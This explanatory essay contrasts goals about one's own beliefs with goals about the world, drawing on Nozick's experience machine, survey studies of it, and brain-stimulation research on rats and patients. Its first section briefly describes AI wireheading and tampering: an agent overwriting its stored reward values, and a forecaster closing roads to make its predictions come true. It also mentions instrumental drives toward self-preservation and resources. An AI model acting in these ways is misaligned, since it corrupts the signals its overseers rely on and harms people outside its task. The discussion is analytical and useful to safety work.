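# The experience machine, wireheading and AI goals about internal states

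## What is a goal about one's own beliefs?

Some goals concern the mind of whoever holds them. A person going to bed may want to be certain that the oven is off, and a student may want to understand the tides. Other goals concern things outside the mind, such as whether the oven is actually off. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can be given either kind. A cleaning robot is meant to produce clean floors, while other systems have objectives defined over their own beliefs, such as predicting well, being certain or learning as much as possible. Older debates have raised versions of the question of whether an objective about one's own beliefs is also a goal about the outside world. Philosophers have approached it through the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank. AI researchers encounter it as wireheading,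 which means obtaining a reward or its signal directly, without bringing about whatever the designers wanted the reward to track.

A *belief-goal* is a goal whose fulfilment depends on what the system (a person, animal or machine) comes to believe or represent. A *world-goal* is one whose fulfilment depends on facts outside the system, whatever the system believes about them. The person at bedtime probably has both goals and never notices, because one trip to the kitchen fulfils both.

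### Beliefs and what carries them

To believe something is to represent the world as being a certain way. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things, often things outside it. A representation's *content* is what it stands for. Someone who sees a cab coming can hail it or jump out of its way because some state in their head has the approaching cab as its content, although the cab is on the road. The state that has the content is called the *vehicle*, which is neural activity in a person and memory cells in a computer. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, stresses that the vehicle is a physical state or structure with causal powers, and that it produces behaviour.

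If a note on the fridge reads "oven off", its vehicle is ink on paper and its content is that the oven is off. Smudging the ink doesn't affect the oven, and turning the oven on makes the note false without changing the ink. Martínez lists misrepresentation, such as taking a white wall for a red one, among the things that theories of representation must allow for. They must also allow representations to be about distant things. Activity in the brain's visual area V4, for example, should count as representing the yellow of a cab rather than the activity in another brain area that helped to cause it. A belief can therefore be about the oven itself and still be false.

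Beliefs also vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these strengths degrees of belief, or credences, and expresses them as numbers, so a person who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8. A rule called conditionalization updates credences on new evidence. It sets the credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to one. Suppose our sleepy cook gives 0.6 to "off", 0.3 to "on low" and 0.1 to "on high". The cook sees no red glow from the hall, which rules out "on high". Dividing the remaining 0.6 and 0.3 by 0.9 gives about 0.67 for "off" and 0.33 for "on low".

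A belief can be confident without being accurate. If we count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, a credence is more accurate the closer it is to the right number. Suppose a cook has a credence of 0.99 that the oven is off. The credence misses the truth by 0.01 if the oven is off and by 0.99 if it is on, but the cook is nearly certain either way. "Be certain" and "be accurate" are therefore different belief-goals, since a cook who is confidently wrong does well only on the first.

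### Goals and how to score them

A goal's *satisfaction condition* is what would have to be true for the goal to be achieved. Identifying it can take some care even in simple cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. The sentence "Nora wants tea" leaves open whether she would be satisfied by having a cup without drinking it, or by drinking one someday. But there is a fact about what would satisfy her, which is most likely drinking a cup in the near future.

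The same entry explains that beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief succeeds when it conforms to the world, while a desire succeeds when the world comes to conform to it. A belief-goal is an odd combination of the two, because it is a desire that requires a belief to change.

The wording of a goal can leave out much of what it takes to satisfy it. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue in *Getting What You Want*, against a common view, that an agent can want something to be true without having a desire that is satisfied in exactly the circumstances where it is true. Their example is Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no desire that a glass of spoiled milk would satisfy. Certainty seems to work the same way. Somebody who asks to be certain that the oven is off would feel cheated if a hypnotist made them certain, so they probably want something narrower,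 like being certain because they have looked. Listeners fill in the missing part when a person states a goal, but nobody fills it in for a formula. If an engineer writes "minimise uncertainty" into a program, the program is scored on low uncertainty, however it came about.

Decision theorists write goals down as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, outcomes are the objects of non-instrumental preferences: things preferred for their own sake and not as a means to something else. When an agent does not know which outcome an act will bring, the theory weights each utility by its probability, given the act, and adds up:

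$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The entry's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry is worth 10 without the umbrella and 5 with it, because carrying it is a burden. Getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

We can extend the entry's example with a pill that makes people believe they are dry in any weather. If the utility function scores the walker's actual condition, taking the pill and leaving the umbrella at home is still worth 4, because the rain still soaks the walker six times in ten. If it scores what the walker believes, the same act is worth 10 whether or not it rains, twice as much as taking the umbrella. Changing what the utility function scores therefore changes the best act, even though the weather,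 the probabilities and the numbers assigned to "wet" and "dry" stay the same.

### What a utility function can score

The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies goals by what they are about. It separates an agent from its environment and traces how each affects the other. The environment's state gives the agent an observation, which changes the agent's internal state. The internal state leads to an action, which changes the environment. A utility function can score the environment's state, the observation, the internal state or the action. The essay's examples are mostly imaginary robots, and the right-hand column below adds examples about four neighbours with lawns.

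| What the utility function scores | Example from the essay | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| World states | A machine that maximises the number of paperclips | Wanting the lawn to be healthy, even while away from home |
| Observations | A bot that builds itself a perfect virtual reality | Wanting to see green from the window, for which good plastic turf would do |
| Internal states | A "happiness bot" concerned only with being happy | Wanting to feel at ease about the lawn |
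| Actions | A "twitch bot" whose only aim is to twitch | Wanting to go out and water every evening, rain or no rain |

Many people value both the state of the world and their own happiness, as the essay acknowledges. Some belief-goals also combine an internal state with something else. "Be certain" depends only on an internal state. "Predict the next observation" compares an internal state with an observation, and "be right about the oven" compares an internal state with a state of the world. A single verdict on belief-goals probably won't fit all of these.

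An outside observer may also struggle to tell which kind of utility function an agent has. The essay imagines Alice, who refuses to enter perfect simulations. The natural explanation is that Alice values the state of the environment, though a utility function over observations would produce the same refusals if it put a huge penalty on observing oneself enter a simulation. The essay recommends choosing the simpler description, which works for Alice but not for a thermostat. A thermostat registers only the air around its sensor, and each reading goes with exactly one internal state, so describing its goal in terms of observations is as simple as describing it in terms of internal states.

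Behaviour sometimes shows what an agent scores. If the whole environment is one switch, and an optimal agent flips it at every step, then the agent cannot be scoring the switch's position alone. An agent that has not yet discovered that it can fool its own sensors is more worrying, because it will act the same whether it scores its observations or the environment. A long record of good conduct is therefore weak evidence about which it scores.

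### Three ways to be "about the world"

When people ask whether a belief-goal is about the world, they may have any of three things in mind.

Beliefs are stored in physical objects, which are part of the world like any others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, through a screen and a controller. Emmy is inside the environment that she is trying to optimise and is made of the same pieces. Every actual person or computer is in Emmy's position, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* acknowledges that its own line between agent and environment belongs to "the map, not the territory". A goal of having certain neurons or memory cells in a certain state is therefore a goal about a part of the world.

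That is true but trivial, because it holds for any goal that a physical system could have about itself, including those of the happiness bot and the twitch bot. It therefore cannot help anyone tell belief-goals from world-goals. The physical sense does point to a risk, however. If the vehicle is an ordinary object, ordinary means can alter it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the computer storing an AI agent's reward values is part of the agent's environment, so a capable enough agent could overwrite them. It could overwrite a belief stored in a memory cell in the same way. Changing a sensor, memory or evaluator so that it no longer tracks what it should is called *tampering*.

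The content sense is stricter. In this sense, a belief-goal is about the world if fulfilling it requires an outside fact. The test is whether the goal can go from success to failure when the world outside changes but all of the system's beliefs stay the same. Suppose that a housemate turns the oven on while the cook sleeps. The cook is still certain that the oven is off, so the goal of being certain is still met, but the goal of being right about the oven has failed.

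The cook's belief is about the oven in both cases, but a goal of having that belief is not therefore about the oven, because a false belief would satisfy it. A belief-goal that passes the test is still not a world-goal. The cook can be right about the oven when it is on, as long as the cook believes that it is on. The goal is met whenever the belief matches the facts, whatever the facts are.

A belief-goal is about the world in the instrumental sense if acting on outside things is the way to fulfil it. The cook who wants only certainty still has to get out of bed and look at the dial, but only as long as there is no easier way to become certain. The umbrella likewise became unnecessary once there was a pill. Acting on outside things can also mean changing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that making the world more predictable might be a good strategy for an AI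 that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. A traffic forecaster with the power to close roads could improve its record this way.

Either of these two senses can hold without the other. Someone may hope to be right about where a great-grandmother was born, which depends on an outside fact that no action can now change. The cook who wants only certainty, by contrast, acts on the kitchen to pursue a goal that can be fulfilled whatever the facts about the kitchen are.

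Arguments about AI can easily confuse the means of pursuing a goal with what fulfils it. One such argument is that a system built to reduce its uncertainty about the climate must measure the climate, and so has a goal about the climate. The premise is about means and the conclusion is about what fulfils the goal, so the premise doesn't support the conclusion once the system has an easier way to become certain. The opposite mistake is to argue that because the system's goal concerns only its own beliefs, it will leave everything else alone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection that capable systems with persistent goals tend to acquire subgoals such as self-preservation and gathering resources, and that a goal of accurate prediction is no exception. The paper's answer relies on how the predictor learns, from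 a fixed body of data and with no reward for what its predictions bring about once people use them, rather than on the claim that an inward goal is harmless.

The practical case is a predictor paired with a chooser of experiments. The predictor is the Scientist AI, a non-agentic system proposed by Bengio and colleagues, which estimates probabilities and explains data without pursuing outcomes. According to *AI Safety* (2026), it cannot raise its training objective by causing changes in the world. The chooser favours experiments with high expected information gain, meaning that their results should greatly change the predictor's probabilities over theories. When people in a laboratory run these experiments, they change the physical world in order to change the predictor's beliefs. A planner in *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research* (2026) also ranks experiments partly by expected information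 gain.

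## What does the experience machine show about caring only for inner states?

The pill in the umbrella example left a walker soaked but convinced of being dry. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that would do much the same for a whole life. Philosophers have mostly used it to argue about what makes a life good for the person living it. It also bears on the more basic question of whether people have world-goals at all. People seem to want to write novels and make friends, but they may want these things only for the experiences that come with them.

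### The machine and its rules

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate a customer's brain so that the customer thinks and feels that they are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. The customer is really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Unlike the electrodes in actual brain-stimulation research, these supply whole simulated lives. Customers pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While in the tank, they don't know they are there and think everything is actually happening.

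Nozick adds conditions to rule out reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with the value of experience. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after them. He also asks readers to ignore who would service the machines and the few moments of distress before plugging in, which are trivial next to a lifetime of bliss.

In 1989 Nozick restated the case and closed some gaps. The breaks are gone, and the choice is whether to enter for the rest of one's life. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Customers forget having chosen to enter, so the thought that it is all artificial cannot spoil their pleasure, and anyone who would find guaranteed success dull can switch on a random device. The alternative is an ordinary life and not, say, a life of torture, which might make almost anything look good. Readers should also set aside how anyone knows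 that they are not already in a machine, and whether the simulated world might count as a real one. (Philosophers usually pursue these questions through the similar case of brains in vats.)

Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug in, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And many want to stay open to contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. Nozick suggests that this last wish explains why arguments about psychoactive drugs get so heated. Some people see the drugs as small experience machines and others see them as a route to a deeper reality, so both sides may want contact with reality but disagree about whether drugs provide it.

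The wish to do things matters most for telling world-goals from belief-goals. Wanting to climb a mountain is a different desire from wanting to seem to climb it, and the machine can satisfy only the second. Nozick points out that we sometimes want an experience only because we first want to do the thing itself. A surgeon probably enjoys the feeling of having completed an operation mainly because a patient is now better, and the feeling would be much less appealing to a surgeon who didn't want to heal people. Nozick also asks why we want to do things rather than merely experience them, but he leaves the question open.

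Nozick imagines two more machines that might supply what the experience machine lacks. The *transformation machine* turns its users into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and the *result machine* produces in the world any result they would have produced. Neither seems enough to him, because he is disturbed that the machines live our lives for us. But someone whose only goal is for a disease to disappear has no reason to object to the result machine. Someone who still objects probably wants to cure the disease personally. That goal is partly about oneself but not about one's experiences, because it requires a real disease, a real cure and a real causal link between the person's own efforts and the cure.

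By 1989 Nozick was describing what the machine lacks as a connection with reality. A feeling of being connected is not enough, since the machine could supply that. True beliefs are not quite enough either, because people also want to explore the world, respond to it and change it. Nozick also considers a machine that gives everybody coordinated parts of the same illusion. Its users would be less alone than in the original, but he still objects to it because people want the world they share to be real. He does not object to short visits, which might be pleasant or teach people something useful.

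### From a refusal to an argument

Most philosophers read the case as an attack on *hedonism* about well-being, the view that lives go well or badly for people only because of the pleasure and pain in them. This is a view about what is good for a person, and not about what is morally right. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the attack to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Plugging in would not be the best thing for someone.
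2. If hedonism is true, it would be.
3. So hedonism is false.

The second premise seems true if the machine works as described, because the machine offers more pleasure than an ordinary life. The remaining question is what supports the first premise.

One obvious argument is that most of us would refuse to plug into the experience machine, so inner states can't be all that matters to how well a life goes. According to Bramble, several critics attribute this argument to Nozick and then attack it. They object that people can want things that are not worth wanting, so a refusal proves nothing about what is best. The argument also seems to assume that lives go better when people get what they want, which no hedonist would grant. Baber (2008) takes this second objection further in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, arguing that the thought experiment presupposes a desire-based account of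 well-being and therefore cannot give anyone a reason to accept or reject any account of well-being.

But Nozick explicitly rejects the argument. In 1989 he writes that the connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. Bramble concludes that Nozick has no argument for the first premise and doesn't think he needs one. Asking readers whether they would plug in gets them to imagine the machine vividly, and most then find the premise obvious. Even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism admit that it seems obvious to them.

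If so, the whole argument rests on an intuition, and anything that discredits the intuition threatens the argument. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi defends a more cautious version: many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation may be that reality is good for them. This version fails if there is a better explanation, and hedonists have proposed several alternatives.

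The hedonist Fred Feldman doubts that Nozick's 1974 text contains any argument about well-being. As Bramble reports, Feldman points out that Nozick writes there about what matters to us and what we would choose, which are psychological matters. Bramble prefers to rely on the 1989 text, where Nozick calls the choice a question of value. If we are interested in goals, however, the important claim is the psychological one, that people want something besides experiences. Hedonism about well-being is compatible with that claim and contradicts only the claim that something besides experiences is good for people. A hedonist can agree that novelists want real readers, and add that real readers make a novelist's life better only if they make it more pleasant.

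### Explaining the refusal away

Some people may refuse to plug in because the machine might break down, the scientists who run it might turn evil, or fanatics might overrun the building. A hedonist would also refuse for these reasons. Bramble suggests asking whether plugging in is best for someone when none of this in fact happens, instead of asking what we would choose, and thinks most people still answer no.

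Other explanations address where the intuition itself comes from. Matthew Silverstein argues that our intuitions about well-being tend to reflect our desires, and that a desire grows stronger when it leads to happiness. The desire to stay in touch with the real world usually makes us happy, while the desire for happiness itself tends to be self-defeating and so weakens. On his account, we come to feel that reality matters in itself, even though we learned to care about it because doing so made us happy. Roger Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself made better hunters and were rewarded with food and status. We would have inherited these attitudes whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good for us.

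Bramble takes these proposals seriously but finds gaps in them. Neither explains why wanting contact with reality for oneself would make someone feel that it is good for people in general. Both also need an account of which intuitions about well-being we can still trust, because a theory of well-being presumably has to start from some. Bramble offers himself as a counterexample, since he finds the first premise highly intuitive but doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. He is an unusual critic of these proposals because he defends hedonism himself, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, on the grounds that nothing can benefit or harm a being without affecting its experience.

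Silverstein and Crisp's arguments support Nozick's view of people's goals, because they try to explain why people want contact with reality and so accept that people do want it. How a desire arose is separate from what would satisfy it. A child may learn to like a tidy room because tidying earned praise, but the adult who now wants a tidy kitchen would not be satisfied by praise if the kitchen were still dirty.

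Silverstein could resist this by holding that every desire is really a desire for pleasure. Buscicchi thinks Silverstein's argument depends on a view of this kind, called psychological hedonism, and objects that the experience machine looks like a counterexample to it. Most people say they prefer the less pleasant option, so psychological hedonists have to claim that an unconscious desire for pleasure somehow makes these people turn pleasure down. Buscicchi does accept a weaker version of the idea. The thought of plugging in is unpleasant, and this may put people off even though Nozick tells them to ignore the distress, just as some people avoid the dentist despite knowing that the visit will help.

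A hedonist can also accept the first premise and give up the second. Feldman proposed a *truth-adjusted* hedonism, in which a pleasure adds more to a person's life if the person takes pleasure in something true. Most pleasures in the machine concern things that are not happening, so they would count for less. The drawback is that how well a life goes now depends partly on outside facts, much as whether the cook is right about the oven depends on the oven.

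Bramble also considers denying the second premise on the grounds that plugging in might kill you. The machine has to erase your memory of choosing it, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". But if someone else plugged you in while you were asleep, there would be no such memory to erase, and being plugged in would still seem worse for you than staying out.

### What people choose when researchers ask

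Nozick relied on his readers' reactions, but philosophers have since run surveys in which most people refused the original offer. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 case to 79 first-year students in philosophy and marketing classes, and 66 (84%) chose reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version, which 71% refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

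Professional philosophers answer much as students do. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 respondents rejected the machine or leaned towards rejecting it, 13% accepted it or leaned that way, and 10% gave some other answer. The survey asked whether they would enter, and PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* considers whether it should have asked if entering is rational. Either question could mislead as a test of hedonism about well-being, because a hedonist with young children might stay out for their sake.

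Some respondents don't accept the rules of the thought experiment. Buscicchi reports that 34% of the students who refused in Weijers's test rejected some part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. He also reports that 9% of those who refused complained that coming out every two years would be depressing. Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in the answers of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose it. One philosopher explained that a girlfriend would be sad. These mistakes probably don't overturn the result, however. If we discard a third of the 66 refusals in Weijers's test and keep all 13 acceptances, about 77% of the remaining students still choose reality.

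A more serious challenge comes from *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes some evidence for it. When researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered a free swap, only about 10% swapped. In a study of electricity customers, one group had reliable but expensive service and the other had cheaper service with more power cuts. Around 60% of each group preferred their own service, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

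Nozick's readers all start out in reality, so this bias might explain their refusal even if they don't value reality itself. In that case, people who started out in the machine should want to stay there. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, undergraduates imagined learning that their whole life so far had come from an experience machine and that they could now unplug. One group heard nothing about their real lives, another learned that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each group had 24 people.

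De Brigard's reversal still has a status quo, which is now the machine. Weijers tried to remove the status quo by asking about 80 students to advise a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose one of the two for good, and will not remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 online respondents a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

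| Version of the choice | Where the person starts | Which life is more pleasant | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 case, tested by Weijers | Reality | The machine | 84% |
| De Brigard: real life is in prison | The machine | The machine | 13% |
| De Brigard: no details of real life | The machine | Unknown | 54% |
| De Brigard: real life is in Monaco | The machine | Probably reality | 50% |
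| Boris, as described by Weijers | Half in each | The machine | 45% |
| Boris, as described by Rowland | Half in each | Neither | 90% |

People's starting point does seem to affect their choice. Half of the Monaco group turned down a millionaire's life to keep a virtual one, and the only obvious attraction of the virtual life was that they were used to it. The 13% figure, which Buscicchi cites as the result of the reversed case, is weaker evidence because it comes from the prison version, where anyone who likes pleasure has a good reason to stay in the machine. The groups were also so small that the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

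But status quo bias doesn't explain why slightly more than half of the no-details group chose to leave a familiar life for one they knew nothing about. It also doesn't explain the bottom row of the table, where 73 of 81 respondents sent Rowland's Boris to reality. Boris has no status quo to protect and no pleasure to gain, so respondents who cared only about those two things should have split roughly evenly. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. That would explain why more than half of the students in Weijers's version sent Boris into the machine, where he had much more pleasure to gain, and why De Brigard's students were more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

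Buscicchi has two objections to Rowland's test. Respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good, and reality required no sacrifice from Boris. Even someone nearly certain of hedonism should take reality when it requires no sacrifice, in case hedonism is false. The first objection is not very damaging, because respondents also explained their choices. According to Rowland, only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most described reality as mattering in itself. The second objection means that the test cannot measure how much people care about reality, but they only need to care about it somewhat to have a world-goal.

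The share of people choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Weijers's Boris case. Weijers attributes 16 points to rewriting the story to remove distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. The last two changes were both meant to weaken status quo bias, so that bias may account for about 24 of the 40 points. Weijers concludes that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories that make well-being depend only on mental states.

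Some of what looks like bias may also be loyalty to particular people. Basil Smith pointed out that leaving the machine in De Brigard's stories might mean losing everyone you know. In online tests, Weijers found that 42% of 140 respondents thought they should accept a place in a machine with simulated, improved versions of their favourite people. Another 101 respondents read that their real family and friends had all entered machines of their own and were now out of reach, and 68% of them thought they should accept. Both groups were offered the simulated company, and only the life outside differed. People seem to prefer reality partly because particular people live in it. A hedonist can reply that life outside had also become lonelier and therefore less pleasant, and these tests don't separate the two explanations.

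The method of delivery also matters. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so Buscicchi regards it as a different thought experiment, in which people choose between pleasure and feelings that fit their situation. More people may have accepted the pill because they would keep most of their contact with the world, or because pills are more familiar than tanks.

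Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes hedonists as concluding from results like these that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism for Nozick to appeal to. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence people's choices, and points to users who find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online virtual world. The surveys do undermine the assumption that nearly everyone would choose reality whatever they had to give up for it. But Second Life is a poor match for the machine, because its users leave their physical surroundings but still know where they are and spend their time there with other real people, which Nozick's customers do not.

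### Do desire theories escape?

If people want real friends and real accomplishments, a natural alternative to hedonism is *desire satisfactionism*, the theory that a life goes well for someone to the extent that they get what they want. A desire is satisfied if what the person wants is actually the case, even if they never find out. The theory seems to handle the machine easily, because a customer who wanted to write a novel hasn't written one, however pleased they feel. Some philosophers hold a variant in which well-being depends on people believing that they have got what they want. As Buscicchi notes, this is another mental-state theory, and the machine is as much of a problem for it as for hedonism.

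The standard theory has its own difficulty because it makes contact with reality good only for people who want it, and some don't. For someone who sincerely prefers the machine and has no contrary desires, the theory implies that plugging in is best. Bramble finds this hard to accept. He writes that when we meet someone who would welcome the machine, we tend to feel that they are making a mistake, and not just about their own preferences. He recommends treating the machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire theories. Nozick would probably agree, since he thinks contact with reality is valuable even for people who don't desire it.

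Lowe and Stenberg argue in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire satisfactionism. They raise two objections: one closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism, and the other is about whether someone who accepts desire satisfactionism should want to form a desire to plug in.

Ordinary life leaves many desires unsatisfied. Suppose a would-be novelist could exchange all of their present desires for a single strong desire to have the machine's experiences. The machine would satisfy this desire completely, so the exchange looks like a great improvement under the theory that satisfied desires make a life go well. Yet the novelist has a strong reason to refuse, because without the desire to write a novel they will never write one. A defender of the theory could insist that only the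 novelist's present desires count, but would then have to explain why the new desire, which would be just as real once the novelist had it, counts for nothing.

The exchange would also replace a person's world-goals with goals that concern only inner states. Desire satisfactionism is neutral between these two kinds of goals. As Buscicchi observes, if all of someone's desires are about mental states, the theory gives the same results as a mental-state theory. We can therefore use it to judge how well a person is doing once we know what they want, but we have to find out what they want in some other way.

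### Wanting it to be so

If hedonism survives all of these objections, two people with identical experiences of writing a novel, one at a desk and one in a tank, are equally well off. But only the person at the desk has written a novel, so if both set out to write one, only that person has succeeded.

Nozick makes the point in 1989 with a man who is happily deceived. The critics who praise his art are pretending, his partner is having affairs and his children detest him, but he will never find out. He takes pleasure in their admiration, fidelity and love because he believes these are real. His pleasure isn't merely in the belief, and he wants, in Nozick's words, for "them to be so". The case doesn't involve a machine. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is much the same, and even Weijers, who rejects the experience machine as evidence, accepts that Kagan's example appears to avoid status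 quo bias, though he warns that psychologists may yet find something else wrong with it.

Someone could refuse the machine without having a world-goal. A person who had only the belief-goal of being right would also refuse, because the machine would give them false beliefs. The difference between the two kinds of goal becomes clear if a friend tells the deceived man everything. His beliefs are then accurate, so if he only wanted to be right, he has what he wanted. But his children still detest him, so if he had the world-goal of being loved by them, learning the truth has not fulfilled it.

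It is coherent and common to have goals about things beyond one's own experience. Parents who buy life insurance want their children to have money after the parents die, even though the parents won't experience it. A pill that made them feel certain the money was there would be cheaper than the premiums and just as reassuring, but few parents would accept it as a substitute. If hedonism is true, a parent who did accept it might lose nothing, but the children would still have no money.

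## How like the experience machine is wireheading?

The reassuring pill would work by making parents believe in money that might not be there. An electric current in the right part of the brain can also replace something an animal would otherwise have to seek, but it doesn't seem to need a false belief. Wireheading is named after this kind of stimulation. Larry Niven's science fiction popularised the word *wirehead* for people addicted to a current in the brain, and AI researchers later borrowed it for programs. Brain stimulation clearly resembles Nozick's tank, but the two are less alike in what the subject believes.

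### Rats that worked for a current

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in the early 1950s. In a 1956 account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds explains that they aimed an electrode at the sleep-control area of a rat's brain and missed. They gave the brain a mild shock whenever the rat entered one corner of a large box, and the rat kept coming back to that corner. Soon they could steer it almost anywhere by stimulating it for each step in the right direction. Then they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. They stimulated it halfway down the right arm, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

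In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each press delivered current during a three-hour session, and then the lever did nothing for 30 minutes. The researchers counted the 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results for 15 rats. Four had electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, and they responded in 75–92% of intervals with the current on and 6–21% with it off. Two rats with electrodes elsewhere responded in no intervals with the current on and 21–31% with it off, so they had apparently learned to avoid it.

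Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported how many times an hour rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. After an hour in the box, rats that got no current pressed about five times an hour or less. Rats with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus commonly pressed around 5,000 times an hour, and the highest rate for any electrode site was 7,000, or nearly two presses a second. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever, and they tolerated more painful shocks to their feet than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate for a meal. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts an unpublished story about macaques that refused to let go of the control until a mechanic rigged up a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear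 to pull it away.

To check whether being in a small box had made the rats press the pedal compulsively, Olds made them run a maze to reach it. Their average time on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. They had not yet been stimulated on those runs, so no recent stimulation had made them want more. They seem to have remembered where the stimulation was and gone to get it.

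### Wanting without liking

Pressing a lever shows only that these rats will work for the current, not that they feel pleasure, although Olds wrote about "pleasure centers". Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades separating *wanting* a reward (the motivation to pursue it) from *liking* it (the pleasure of having it).

Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used these expressions to measure liking in rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reports that stimulation made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal but didn't make them show more liking for sweet tastes. If anything, they showed more disgust. Removing dopamine, a chemical messenger that these electrodes indirectly release, has the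 opposite effect on eating. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of their dopamine in two key brain regions. They never ate or drank voluntarily, but they showed normal liking when researchers infused a sweet solution into their mouths.

Berridge had expected the opposite. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), he recalls mostly accepting that dopamine was the brain's pleasure mechanism until his own results contradicted that view. The eating experiment doesn't settle what the current itself feels like. Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge that an electrode could produce a pleasant state without changing the taste of food, so they turned to human patients.

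The most famous of these is B-19, a young man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath treated for depression and, unethically, for being gay. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the electrode gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". But Berridge and Kringelbach note that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that it felt good, and that the stimulation made him want sex more and never served as a substitute for it. BBC's *The science of addiction* goes further than the evidence when it states that he didn't seem to enjoy the experience at all.

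More recent patients provide better evidence because their doctors recorded what they said. In a 2008 study of electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, close to where B-19's electrode was, patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change but said he had never visited Cologne's cathedral and planned to go soon. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again.

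But some electrodes do produce pleasure. Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013) report in *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* that stimulation produced orgasmic ecstasy in a patient with epilepsy. So a wirehead could be blissful, but frantic lever-pressing is poor evidence of bliss. Olds came to a similar view in his last publication, in 1977, where he left open whether the effects of his electrodes had anything like pleasure in common.

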